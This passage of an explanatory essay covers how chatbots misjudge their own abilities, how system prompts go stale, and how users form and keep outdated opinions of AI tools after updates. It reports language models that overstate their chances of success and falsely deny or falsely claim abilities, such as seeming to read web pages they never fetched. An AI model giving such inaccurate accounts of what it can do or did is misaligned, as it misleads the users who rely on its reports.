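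Models were still poor at predicting which subjects would be hard when they had only a description, which is discouraging for users. With the exact questions, the correlation was +0.43 when models predicted their own scores and +0.40 when they predicted those of AI agents in general. With only a description, it was +0.06, even though the models largely did worse on the same subjects. Someone who asks a chatbot whether it is better at law or at chemistry is in much the same position, because they give it no exact questions. The evaluation covers how difficulty varies between subjects, not how much a model has improved on last year's.

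### Predicting success on a task

The useful number for a user is the probability p that the model will get their particular task right, which they can compare with their reliance threshold. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to estimate this probability for 1,140 short Python problems, and later gave them the same problems to solve. The prompt told the models that a wrong prediction could lead to a very costly mistake.

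Every model overestimated its success rate, but most could tell easier tasks from harder ones to some extent. Barkan and colleagues measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen task it solves than to one it fails. Most models scored above 0.5, the score expected from guessing. Anthropic's more capable models were less overconfident and better at telling the tasks apart, but OpenAI's and Meta's models showed no such trend.

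A second experiment tested how the models used their estimates. Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, paying $1 for correct code and charging $1 for incorrect code. In the terms used earlier, b and c are equal, so the reliance threshold is 50%. They drew the tasks from 271 that every model could solve and 193 that none could, and used all 512 sequences of solvable and unsolvable tasks. On average, a model would break even if it accepted every contract or declined every contract, and would earn 50 cents per contract if it could tell the tasks apart perfectly.

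After each contract it accepted, the model learned whether its code had passed. All the models kept predicting success more than half the time, even though they had failed half of such tasks. Anthropic's Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to decline more contracts, and their profits rose considerably. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and made roughly no profit. The models' decisions were approximately rational given their own estimates, so their losses came mainly from overestimating their chances of success. Real work may be harder to judge, since many tasks fall between those that every model solves and those that no model solves.

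In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 software problems from SWE-Bench Verified and estimated their chance of success again after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Models with reasoning switched on did no better than those without. A chatbot's growing confidence halfway through a long job is therefore poor evidence that the job is going well.

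These findings are also going out of date. The newest models Barkan and colleagues tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, have both since been replaced, and in the first two experiments the models had to answer without reasoning. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, some of them newer, on 38 kinds of task and also found that the models' stated confidence was too optimistic.

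Bhattacharyya and colleagues also asked the models to rate things other than confidence, from 1 to 10, after answering. Ratings of how much effort the task took and how able the model was to do it often predicted failure better than confidence did. On standard tasks, the best single rating raised the AUROC by an average of 10.1 percentage points for commercial models and 8.4 for open ones. Users would probably get smaller gains, because the researchers picked the best rating for each model after seeing the results. Asking a chatbot how much effort a question took may still be more informative than asking whether it is sure.

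### Why a chatbot can be too modest and too confident

The false denials on the forum and the overconfidence that Barkan and colleagues measured are different errors, and the same model can make both. A false denial gets a fact about the product wrong, such as whether it has a search tool, while overconfidence is an error about how well the model will perform. For example, a chatbot might wrongly tell a user that it can't open a file, and later say that its faulty code will work.

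Users underuse a chatbot that wrongly denies an ability and rely too much on one that overstates what it can do. A user who assumes that chatbots always understate their abilities, or always overstate them, will correct one of these errors but make the other worse. Researchers have measured overconfidence on more than a thousand tasks, but the denials are known from forum posts and OpenAI's help page, and nobody appears to have counted how often they happen.

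Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn a general picture of AI assistants from text written about them. Much of that text is older than the model, so chatbots may describe an earlier generation of AI. No one seems to have tested this directly. Researchers could do so by giving several generations of a developer's models the same tasks, asking the newest to predict its own scores, and checking which model's scores the predictions fit best. The nearest existing result is that frontier models' predictions fit smaller models about as well as they fit the frontier models themselves. Most of those smaller models were also recent, so the comparison can't show whether chatbots describe older AI.

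Barkan and colleagues found that every model they tested overestimated how often it would succeed. That result counts against the simplest version of this explanation, because a model that judged itself by descriptions of weaker systems should underestimate its success. Old text could still explain why a model denies having a tool that earlier chatbots lacked, but this is so far an inference.

### Training a model to judge itself

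Developers could try to train self-knowledge into models that lack it, but the training also changes the models. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of each model's tendency to agree, then measured that tendency again. The models became much better at predicting it, but the tendency had shifted in all four. Blandfort and Pawar single out Llama 3.3 70B, which shifted most, as partly describing its behavior before fine-tuning.

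The correlations show more clearly for Qwen2.5-72B than for Llama that a model can keep predicting its old behaviour after training. Qwen's predictions after training correlated at 0.95 with its old behaviour and 0.85 with its new behaviour. Llama's correlated at 0.74 with its old behaviour and 0.93 with its new behaviour, so it is clearer that Llama changed than that it kept predicting its old behaviour.

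The skill was also narrow. When Blandfort and Pawar instead trained Llama to predict features of its next reply, such as the second word, its accuracy rose from 46% to 74%, but its descriptions of how it tends to behave hardly improved (the correlation went from +0.18 to +0.19).

Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, had more success with a simpler question. Their models had to decide, before answering, whether to solve a problem or pass it to a stronger system. The researchers let each model attempt every problem five times and used the results to determine which decision was correct. They compared ordinary fine-tuning on these correct decisions with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes decisions and receives +1 for a correct one and −1 for a wrong one. Because either method might change what a model can do, they retested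 every model after training.

In mathematics, reinforcement learning raised the quality of these decisions by the model Qwen3-4B from 0.51 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect, and preserved its problem-solving ability. Fine-tuning on the answer key alone lowered the score to 0.41 and left the model with 13% of its original ability. Across all six models, reinforcement learning preserved about 100% of ability in both mathematics and science, although in science it did not always produce the best decisions.

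These were small models, the largest with 14 billion parameters. The definition of "can solve" was also generous, since in mathematics one correct answer in five attempts was enough. A model with a one-in-five chance on each attempt would pass about two times in three (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). When it passed, its decision to go ahead would count as correct, but it would be no use to someone who relies on a model only when it has at least a 75% chance of being right. The answer key also records what only one version of the model could solve, so a developer that later changes the model for other reasons would need to check whether the trained judgments are still accurate.

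### Giving the model current facts

Developers can correct a model's facts about the product much more easily than its estimates of its own success. Anthropic's system prompts show that such corrections work but soon need updating. On 30 October 2026, the prompt for Opus 5 listed Claude Fable 5.1 among the company's most recent models, and the 9 November version listed Fable 5.2 instead. The update left at least one outdated line, a quotation from a blog post that calls Opus 5 Anthropic's "next-most-capable model" after Fable 5, although both versions also list Opus 5.5.

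The prompt for Haiku 4.5 became more seriously outdated. The November 2025 version listed a few products, followed by the sentence "There are no other Anthropic products." The next version, dated 18 January 2026, mentioned Cowork, a new desktop tool for automating work with files. Between Cowork's launch and that edit, Haiku 4.5 could have followed Anthropic's instructions and wrongly told a user who asked about Cowork that it didn't exist.

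The January version dropped the sentence and included a note that Anthropic's products may have changed since the last edit. It also listed three models, all numbered 4.5, as the most recent, which became false eighteen days later when Anthropic released Opus 4.6. In September, Willison found that the January text was still the newest published prompt for Haiku 4.5. Some users may have had a newer one, because Anthropic publishes only one version of the prompt for each current model, the version it uses in some chats with web search turned off.

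A system prompt can also contain the developer's praise for its own product. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026) shows that the company's prompt on 9 June 2026 called Fable 5 "the most intelligent generally available model". By November, Anthropic had reached Fable 5.2. A user who hears such a claim from the model cannot see when the claim was written.

These updates also do not reach everyone who talks to Claude, because they do not apply to the API, which other companies use to build the model into their own products. A bank that uses Claude for customer service, for example, has to write and maintain its own description of what the chatbot can do.

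### Looking things up and trying them

A developer can have the model fetch facts when someone asks, so that they don't have to be in the prompt. Anthropic does this in Claude Code, its programming tool. An instruction that Willison extracted sends the model to an index of the current documentation for questions such as "can Claude Code do..." and "are you able...". When Willison asked why one of his "hooks" (commands that run automatically at a set point) had not run, Claude Code fetched the index and two pages about hooks, then found the mistake in his settings.

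He wished that ChatGPT and Claude's chat app would do the same. A year later, the published prompt for Opus 5 in the chat app still says that the model has no access to documentation and should refer users to Anthropic's website for most product questions. This avoids a confident wrong answer, but users have to look up the answer themselves.

According to Willison, the April 2026 prompt for Opus 4.7 also required the model to search for a suitable tool before concluding that it lacked an ability, such as access to the user's calendar or past conversations. It could say that it had no access only if the search found nothing. The published November prompt for Opus 5 has no such rule, although an unpublished version might. Neither Anthropic nor Willison gives figures on whether the rule reduced false denials of ability.

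On its help page, OpenAI advises users to ask ChatGPT to do something, such as save a note to memory, instead of asking whether it can. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT can report which features are active in a chat but can't predict whether a tool will work before trying it. The advice is sensible when ChatGPT has wrongly told a user that it can't do something, since one successful attempt shows that it can.

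Trying out an ability is a less reliable check when a chatbot falsely claims to have it. When people pasted web addresses into ChatGPT in 2023, its replies looked as if it had read the pages. A test needs a result that the model could not have guessed, such as a figure from the middle of the page, or one that the user can check elsewhere, such as a saved note that appears in the settings.

On the same help page, OpenAI also suggests telling ChatGPT, "You now have access to memory," if it keeps denying a feature that should be available. This may correct the error when the statement is true, but it carries a similar risk, because a false statement could turn a correct denial into a false claim. The forum user who blamed the April 2023 cutoff had warned that people who tell the model untrue things about itself are prompting it to make things up.

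Documentation can confirm that ChatGPT opens spreadsheets, and a successful attempt can confirm that it opened a particular one, but neither shows how often it will add up the columns correctly. To estimate that, the user has to test it on several similar tasks with known answers, and a small test gives only a rough estimate. If a chatbot gets 16 out of 20 right, its success rate on that sample is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. A user who needs a success rate of at least 75% would still not know whether to rely on it.

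## Why people keep an old opinion of a tool that has changed

Someone who has used a tool already has evidence about it, which an update can make misleading. Suppose a user asks a chatbot ten spreadsheet questions and it gets three right. Beforehand they had no idea how good it was, so they treated every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely (a "uniform prior"). On that assumption, after s successes in n tries, the estimated chance that the next try succeeds is

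(s + 1)/(n + 2),

which here is 4/12, or about 33%. The developer then replaces the model, and the chatbot now gets 90% of such questions right.

Suppose the user makes m further tries, 90% of them succeed, and old and new tries count equally. The estimate is then (4 + 0.9m)/(12 + m), which passes 80% only after more than 56 tries. A user who learns of the change and starts over has an estimate of (1 + 0.9m)/(2 + m), which passes 80% after more than 6 tries. If the user gave up after the first ten questions, the estimate stays at 33%.

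The delay depends on how reliable the user needs the tool to be. The table shows how many more tries, rounded up, are needed before the estimate passes each of three possible thresholds for relying on the tool.

| Reliance threshold | Old tries count in full | Old tries count half | User starts afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 34 | 19 | 4 |
| 0.80 | 57 | 32 | 7 |

Few people keep a tally like this, but many form an overall impression in roughly the same way. Weighting every try equally is correct for a tool that never changes, but not for one that has been updated without notice.

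### Noticing a change from the results alone

In principle, a user could detect a large improvement quickly without an announcement. If the old model succeeds 30% of the time and a new one would succeed 90% of the time, a success is three times as likely with the new model as with the old one. If the user initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the developer has changed the model, the odds are 1 to 9. Three successes in a row multiply those odds by 27, giving 3 to 1, or a 75% chance that the model is new. Small improvements are much harder to detect. If an update raises the success rate from 80% to 85%, each success multiplies the odds by 1.0625, and the same user would need 37 successes in a row to reach even odds.

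Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, tested how well people reason about such changes. A computer began by drawing balls from a bin of mostly red ones, and before each draw it might switch permanently to a bin of mostly blue ones. The screen always showed the chance of a switch (2%, 5%, 10% or 20% per draw) and the colour mix in the bins (60:40, 75:25 or 90:10). Forty participants at the University of Chicago each watched 18 sequences of ten balls. After every ball they stated the probability that the switch had happened, and better estimates earned more money.

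People adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but usually not far enough. A blue ball typically raised their estimate by 8.4 percentage points, when the correct increase under the laws of probability was 15.8. They under-reacted in 11 of the 12 combinations of settings, most strongly when switches were frequent and the bins were very different. In that case, the typical increase was 11.6 points, when it should have been 23.1.

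In another experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball. They should have switched to blue once the probability that the bin had changed passed 0.5. When changes were frequent and the bins very different, they waited on average until that probability was 0.90. When changes were rare and the bins similar, they switched at 0.11. Overall, they changed their predictions 42% more often than an ideal reasoner would have, so people do not always keep old beliefs too long.

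People respond mainly to the results in front of them, and too little to how often the process changes and how informative each result is. Massey and Wu call this "system neglect". Their participants improved a little after the first few sequences of results, but the bias persisted even though they learned after every sequence whether and when the process had changed.

Developers change chatbots often. If users behave like these participants, they will be slow to recognise a large improvement on tasks with clear right answers, and too quick to see one when a rarely updated tool has a lucky run. This is an extrapolation, since the participants knew the exact chance of a change and chatbot users do not. Each sequence also had at most one change, while a chatbot may change again before the user notices the first change.

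### Early errors and later trust

*The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) reports an experiment on first impressions of a simulated image classifier. Participants looked at 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods, each with a name from the classifier and a highlighted area that supposedly explained the choice. Nineteen names were right and 21 were wrong. Some participants saw all the right names first, and the others saw all the wrong names first. All participants rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7 after every five photographs.

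The analysis covered 111 people: 55 with at least a year of university coursework in entomology and 56 novices, mostly computing students. For anyone who saw the wrong names first, the classifier behaved like a tool that improves partway through, with 21 failures followed by 19 successes.

The experts in that group started with low trust, and it rose only slightly. Asked afterwards how their trust had changed, 8 of the 27 said it had risen, 11 said they had not trusted the system at all, and 5 said their trust had fallen. One had noticed that the names got much better towards the end, but still distrusted the system because the early mistakes were "too scandalous". Of the 28 experts who saw the right names first, 21 said their trust had started high and then dropped.

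Some of this difference in average trust over the session would appear even among people who kept a perfect tally, because after 25 photographs one group had seen 19 right names and the other had seen 4. By the end, however, everyone had seen 19 right names out of 40. The experts' final estimates of the system's accuracy still depended on the order of the results, so the early results did carry extra weight. On a separate trust questionnaire at the end, the effect of order across all participants fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055).

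Even a perfect tally would have misled the experts who saw the errors first, because it would have put the classifier's accuracy at about 48% when it had just named 19 photographs correctly in a row. Their distrust was reasonable given the whole session, but it didn't match how well the classifier was now performing. Nobody had told them that its performance might change. The session also took only about 20 minutes, so the study can't show whether such distrust would last for weeks. Experiments in which researchers update an AI system partway through a task are closer to what happens after a real release.

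The order of the names made no significant difference among the novices, who trusted the system either way and overestimated its accuracy. Nourani and colleagues suggest that the novices could not recognise the system's errors. Being unable to recognise errors changes which false beliefs last longest.

### When people learn that the old information is wrong

In the spreadsheet example, learning about the update cut the number of further tries from more than 56 to more than 6. The lower number applies only if people can set aside what they believed before, and psychologists have found that people have difficulty doing this.

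The best-known experiments use a story about a warehouse fire. Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, gave 64 students a series of 13 short reports on the investigation. Some students read that a closet held cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders, and later read a correction saying that the closet had been empty. The control group read from the start that it was empty. All the students then answered questions such as what could have caused the explosions. A coder who did not know which version each student had read counted the answers that fitted carelessly stored paint and gas.

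Students who read the correction immediately after the false report gave an average of 4.0 such answers, those who read it several reports later gave 3.5, and the control group gave 1.3. More than 90% of the students in each corrected group remembered the correction, so forgetting does not explain the difference. They knew that the closet was empty but still reasoned as if it were not, which psychologists call the "continued influence effect".

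The effect may be smaller than the early work suggested. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It’s false*, repeated an experiment from Johnson and Seifert's 1994 paper online with 44 French speakers. Participants divided points among possible explanations. Those who had read the false report and its correction gave 21.7 of 60 points to explanations based on it, compared with 15.8 in the control group. The standardised difference between the groups was 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 1.29), less than half the 1.52 of the original experiment. Laurent and colleagues also cite a version by Connor Desai and Reimers that found no difference between the groups, although its control group had read a denial that mentioned the paint and gas, and a meta-analysis that found corrections reduce belief in false information.

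A correction can work better when it offers another explanation. In a further experiment with 81 students, *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (Johnson and Seifert, 1993) compared a correction that only said the closet was empty with one that also reported evidence of arson. Students who never received a correction gave an average of 4.32 answers based on the paint and gas. The average was 4.14 with the plain correction and 2.60 with the one that added arson. Students who had read only about arson averaged 2.10. Students given the other cause still mentioned the paint and gas about as often as those who had read no correction, so the old information had not disappeared.

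Warning people in advance also helps only partly. According to *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), readers who had first read a detailed explanation of the effect relied less on outdated information, but still relied on it to some extent.

The claims in these experiments were false from the start, whereas an outdated capability statement was once true. Bjork and Bjork (1996) argue in *Continuing Influences of To-Be-Forgotten Information* that outdated information becomes harder to recall after new learning replaces it, but stays in memory at almost full strength, as recognition tests show. A lecturer may therefore know that ChatGPT can search the web and still set an assignment on the assumption that it can't discuss this year's news. The arson result suggests that a correction should explain what has replaced the old limit, not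 only say that the limit is gone. However, none of this research involved chatbots, and its participants couldn't look inside the closet. A chatbot user can try the new ability, which is probably more persuasive than reading about it.

### Why false pessimism can outlast false optimism

People who have a low opinion of something are less likely to try it again and find out that they are mistaken. Denrell and March (2001) call this the "hot stove effect" in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, not even a cold one. People repeat what has worked and avoid what has not. They therefore find out when they have overrated an option, because they keep choosing it, but never learn that they have underrated one, because they stop.

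People who give up on a tool after a few bad results can underrate it even if it never changes. Suppose a chatbot is right 70% of the time, and each new user tries it three times and gives up if at least two answers are wrong. The chance of that is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or about 22%. Most of these users would be abandoning a tool that suits them, and none would get any further evidence. Some of the others overrate the chatbot after a lucky start, but they keep using it, so their estimates move towards 70%.

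An update makes the imbalance worse. Take two people who both need a tool to be right 75% of the time:

- **The pessimist** saw 3 successes in 10 and estimates 33%. An update raises the true rate to 90%. The pessimist has stopped using the tool, so the estimate never changes.
- **The optimist** saw 9 successes in 10 and estimates 83%. An update lowers the true rate to 60%. The optimist keeps using the tool, and if 60% of the new answers are right, the estimate falls below 75% after 7 more tries.

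Both counted old and new tries equally, so the optimist was no better at noticing change. The optimist simply had new results to count.

People can keep an outdated opinion of a tool even if they still use it occasionally. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to people who use an option less after bad results but do not abandon it. In the table above, a user with a threshold of 75% who counts old tries in full needs 34 further tries. That takes less than a month at ten tries a week but nearly three years at one a month, and the developer will probably have replaced the model several times in those three years.

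Groups can also keep an old opinion. Le Mens, Kovacs and colleagues (2023) describe a "Collective Hot Stove Effect" in shared valuations. For example, if one member of a department reports that a chatbot is useless and the others never try it, nobody there will see the results that could change the department's opinion.

According to Denrell and March, people are more willing to try risky and new options when they learn slowly or imprecisely, or remember past results less reliably. A user who vaguely remembers a chatbot's failures may therefore be more likely to discover that it has improved than one who kept careful notes. But the same tendencies make people more likely to persist with options that are poor and don't improve.

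The hot stove effect is strongest when people learn about a tool only by choosing to use it. People who avoid chatbots still see what colleagues produce with them and may read AI-written summaries above search results. How much this weakens the effect depends on whether they recognise good output as coming from the tool they rejected.

### When false optimism lasts longer

The optimist above noticed every wrong answer. Many users can't, like the novices who accepted the wrong names for insects. Suppose a user spots only a fraction d of the errors and counts everything else as a success. If the tool is right with probability p, its success rate will appear to be

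1 − d(1 − p).

If a tool is right 60% of the time and a user catches half of its errors, it will appear to be right 80% of the time. The optimist's estimate would settle there, above the 75% threshold, and further use would not lower it. It would fall below 75% only if the user caught more than 62.5% of the errors.

False optimism about a tool can outlast false pessimism where checking its work is hard or rare. A programmer whose code crashes finds out at once, but a manager who asks for a summary of a long report may never compare the two. The manager then counts each unnoticed error as a success and grows more confident in the tool. The manager also relies on the tool every day, while someone who underestimates it still works by a method they understand.

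Expertise lets people catch a tool's mistakes, which protects them from false optimism but also gives them bad first impressions that can make them stop trying the tool.

### Opinions of chatbots in 2026

In April 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described a pattern among chatbot users that is similar to the hot stove effect. According to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, he said some people had tried the free version of ChatGPT or its voice mode, seen silly mistakes and formed their opinion of AI from them. He contrasted them with people who used the latest models for professional programming, mathematics or research and had seen enormous progress that year. Karpathy thought the two groups were talking past each other.

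He attributes the old opinion partly to the age of the model and partly to the kind of task people use it for. Developers can train a model efficiently on tasks where a computer can check the result, for example by testing whether a program runs, so progress has been fastest there. Writing and advice have no such check, and models have improved less at them. Someone who uses a chatbot only to draft emails may therefore see little change even with the newest model. They are mistaken only if they conclude that models have not improved at programming either.

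Willison (2026) pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode then ran on a much older and weaker model than the best one available in writing. When asked for its knowledge cutoff, it gave April 2024, which Willison took as a sign that the model dated from the time of GPT-4o. A chatbot's statements about itself are weak evidence, as its false denials of web access show, but it would be odd for a new model to report a cutoff two years in the past. Willison remarked that people naturally expect the AI they can speak with to be the smartest one.

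This is a different problem from holding an old opinion. A person who tried voice mode that month was learning about a model from an earlier generation, even though their experience of the product was recent. Advice to "try it again" would not have helped unless it specified which version to try.

Karpathy and Willison both follow the field closely, but neither measured how many people hold outdated opinions. Karpathy was describing reactions he saw on social media, where people who post about AI's mistakes or successes are unlikely to represent users in general. His account also doesn't establish whether people think well of AI because they use the best models for programming, or pay for those models because AI already worked well on their tasks. The models that The Decoder named as the latest, GPT-5.4 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.6, have since been replaced, so even the well-informed group's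 opinions from April are now out of date.

There seems to be no survey that compares users' beliefs about a chatbot with its current performance on the same tasks. Ordinary polls about trust in AI can't show whether users' beliefs are out of date, because a person who reports low trust may be right. Researchers would have to show people specific tasks, ask how often the chatbot they have access to would succeed, and then run those tasks on that version. They would also have to ask which version each person last used, when, and for what. If the hot stove effect matters here, underestimates should be most common among people who stopped using chatbots after bad results, and should grow with the time since they stopped. Overestimates should be most common among regular users on tasks they can't check. Researchers would need to analyze people who never found a use for chatbots separately, since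 they may have stopped for reasons unrelated to quality.

### When keeping an old opinion is reasonable

An unchanged opinion can still be correct. The user's version may not have improved, as with voice mode in April 2026 or a workplace product that still runs an old model. A new model may also have improved only at tasks the user never gives it, as with someone who only uses it to draft emails.

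Announcements are also poor evidence of whether a tool can do a particular job. Developers choose which results to publish and have an interest in publishing good ones. Independent measurements can also mislead readers who apply them too widely, as METR's own warnings about messy tasks show. A user who has heard several times that a new model changes everything, and found each time that it still can't reconcile their accounts, has good reason to be cautious about the next announcement.

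Reacting too readily to signs of change can also be a mistake. Massey and Wu mention Xerox, which saw Japanese chip makers move towards X-ray-based manufacturing in the late 1980s and redirected substantial resources to it. The expected shift never came. Their opposite example is the bicycle maker Schwinn, which dismissed mountain bikes as a fad and lost its lead in the American market. They caution against reading too much into such stories, since it is easy to see afterwards which company should have changed course.

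Finally, testing takes time, and whether it is worthwhile depends mainly on how much the person would use the tool. The user in the earlier example gains one hour from a correct answer and loses three from a wrong one, so accepting answers from a tool that is 90% reliable would save them an average of 0.6 hours each. If they see a one in four chance that the update has made the tool that reliable, and otherwise expect no benefit, the expected gain from testing is 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 hours per future answer. A five-hour test would then recover its time after about 34 answers, assuming that it gives the right verdict. Someone with ten such questions a day would reach that number within a week, but someone with one a month would need almost three years and can sensibly keep the old opinion as long as they remember how old it is.

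A smaller test can reduce that effort. The user in the spreadsheet example still has the seven questions that the chatbot got wrong, and by now probably knows the answers. Asking them again would take a few minutes. These questions are likely to be harder than average, so a tool that is right 90% of the time overall might still miss several. But if it now gets most of them right, the user has good reason to run the longer test.

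## A more accurate update that made people's decisions worse

Asking a chatbot the questions it once got wrong shows what an update has fixed but doesn't reveal new errors on other questions. A new model can be more accurate overall and still fail at something the old one did well. Users who learned to trust the old model on those tasks may have stopped checking its answers.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will soon return to hospital. She can place those patients in an expensive support programme. The system is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is right 98% of the time but makes errors on elderly patients. She doesn't know about these errors,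 so she may make wrong decisions about some of those patients.

### The compatibility score

The doctor is hypothetical, but Bansal and colleagues also propose a way to measure the problem. Their "compatibility score" is the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right:

C = (cases both models get right) / (cases the old model gets right).

Suppose both versions assess the same 1,000 patients. The old one gets 950 right and 50 wrong. The new one gets 20 wrong, all of which the old one got right. Both get 930 right, so C = 930/950, or about 0.98.

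That is the lowest score possible here, even though it looks reassuring. The new version makes only 20 errors, so it can't fail on more than 20 of the cases the old version got right. In general, if the old accuracy is a₁ and the new accuracy is a₂, C can't fall below (a₁ + a₂ − 1)/a₁. When both versions are very accurate, the score is close to 1 no matter which cases the new version gets wrong.

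The score also doesn't reflect where the new errors occur. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 patients are elderly and all 50 of the old version's errors were among the other 800. The doctor checks the predictions for those 800 and accepts the rest unchecked. If she catches every error among the predictions she checks, none of the old version's errors get past her. The new version reduces the total from 50 errors to 20, but all 20 are among elderly patients, so the number that get past her rises from 0 to 20. Its accuracy on elderly patients has dropped from 100% to 90%, which is too low for a doctor who needs 95% accuracy to rely on the predictions.

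If the score counted only the patients on whom the doctor trusts the system, it would be 180/200, or 0.90, which would reveal more of the problem. Bansal and colleagues call an update "locally compatible" with a user if it makes no new errors on the cases where that user trusts the system. Developers with many users rarely know what each of them trusts, so they usually have to use the overall score.

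### The experiment

Bansal and colleagues used a game to test the effect of updates. They hired players through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to decide whether objects on an assembly line were defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer for each object. The correct answers were random, so nobody could become good at the task itself, but players could learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

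The game had 150 rounds. In each one, the player either accepted Marvin's answer or pressed "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. The player saw the result after every round.

Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a player who always accepted earned an average of

0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per round.

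Always pressing "compute" earned nothing either. Players could make money only by learning when to trust Marvin, and a player who knew exactly which objects it got wrong would earn 3.2 cents per round on average (0.8 × 4).

At round 75, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For one group of players, the kind of object it got wrong stayed the same. A second group received a compatible update, and Marvin now failed on only some of the objects it had failed on before, such as small blue squares instead of all blue squares. A third group received an incompatible update, and Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously got right.

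The payoffs show why the last two groups could get such different results. The table gives the average earnings per round for a player who knew the old errors perfectly, assuming that all the errors after the incompatible update were new.

| Update | Player keeps the old rule | Player has learned the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 cents | – |
| Compatible | 3.2 cents | 3.4 cents |
| Incompatible | 0.2 cents | 3.4 cents |

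If a player notices no change, a compatible update only leads them to press "compute" more often than necessary, but an incompatible one leads them to accept every new error.

Players given the incompatible update did worse than Bansal and colleagues estimated they would have done with no update, while those given the compatible update did better. Performance stabilised again as players learned the new errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), a companion study by the same team, shows how slow this learning can be. The AI, Marvin, failed on small circles. One player first learned to reject its answers on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and made most of the wrong decisions before round 45.

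The comparison with no update is less reliable than the comparison between the groups. All three groups received an update, so the no-update line in the results appears to be an extrapolation from the first half of the game. Without an update, the players might have kept improving or become bored.

Bansal and colleagues also don't mention telling the players about the change. If the players weren't warned, their position was like the doctor's. Had they known, they could have pressed "compute" for a few rounds and compared the results with Marvin's answers, which would probably have reduced their losses.

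The short game also put the incompatible update at a disadvantage. For a player who knew Marvin's errors, the extra accuracy was worth at most 0.2 cents per round, or 15 cents over the remaining 75 rounds, which is less than the 16 cents lost by accepting a single wrong answer. An incompatible update could have paid off in a longer game or with a larger gain in accuracy. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a more accurate system can lead to worse decisions, but not that it usually does.

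Real users may take longer to recover from an update than the players did, because the players saw the result of every decision immediately, while the doctor has to wait to see which patients return to hospital.

### New errors from ordinary retraining

Bansal and colleagues also checked how often retraining produces new errors on real data. They compared a classifier trained on 200 examples with one trained on 5,000, on three prediction tasks, using logistic regression (a simple statistical method) and a small neural network. The table shows averages over 500 runs. AUROC here measures how well a classifier ranks cases by risk.

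| Task | Classifier | Old AUROC | New AUROC | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Loan default | Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Loan default | Neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Death in hospital | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Death in hospital | Neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

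Ranking, measured by AUROC, improved every time, but the new classifier got between a quarter and three-fifths of the old one's correct predictions wrong. The classifier that lost three-fifths, for a compatibility of 0.40, may not have been more accurate in the ordinary sense, because AUROC can rise while the share of correct yes-or-no predictions falls. At that compatibility, the new classifier can match the old one's accuracy only if the old one was right at most 62.5% of the time. Going from 200 examples to 5,000 is also a bigger change than most updates to a mature product.

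Ordinary training pays no attention to the old model. It minimises a "loss" L, which is larger the less probability the model gives to the right answer. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty for new errors:

L_c = L + λD.

D equals L on cases that the old model got right, and zero on all others. Each case that the old model got right therefore has a weight of 1 + λ in training. With λ = 1, for example, an error on one of these cases counts twice as much as the same error elsewhere.

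Developers can raise λ to get more compatibility. In the tests with logistic regression, the first gains in compatibility reduced predictive performance only slightly, but high compatibility reduced it noticeably more, since training has to put less weight on fixing old errors. Two alternative penalties, which trained the new model to match the old one's probabilities, did worse. One of them also pushed the new model to reproduce the old one's mistakes.

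### New errors in language models

Researchers who study language models call an error that an update introduces a "negative flip", but they calculate the rate differently. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides the number of flips by the number of cases the old model got right, which gives 1 − C. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) divides by all cases, which can make an update look much safer when the old model was weak. In one *MUSCLE* test, Microsoft's small model Phi 1 solved 3.4% of a set of school mathematics problems. Updating to Phi 1.5 produced flips on 2.0% of all the problems, which was 59% of those Phi 1 had solved.

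Sheng and Lu tested five updates to small, openly available models on six benchmarks. The share of old successes lost ranged from 2.6% to 55.2%. The largest loss came from an update to a Mistral model that raised its score on a mathematics test by 1.8 percentage points. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, each update lost 25% to 29% of the old successes.

Some of those losses are probably just lucky guesses that the new model didn't repeat. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, estimate the share of questions that would go from right to wrong by luck alone as

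(1 − a₁)/(k − 1) × (1 − a₂),

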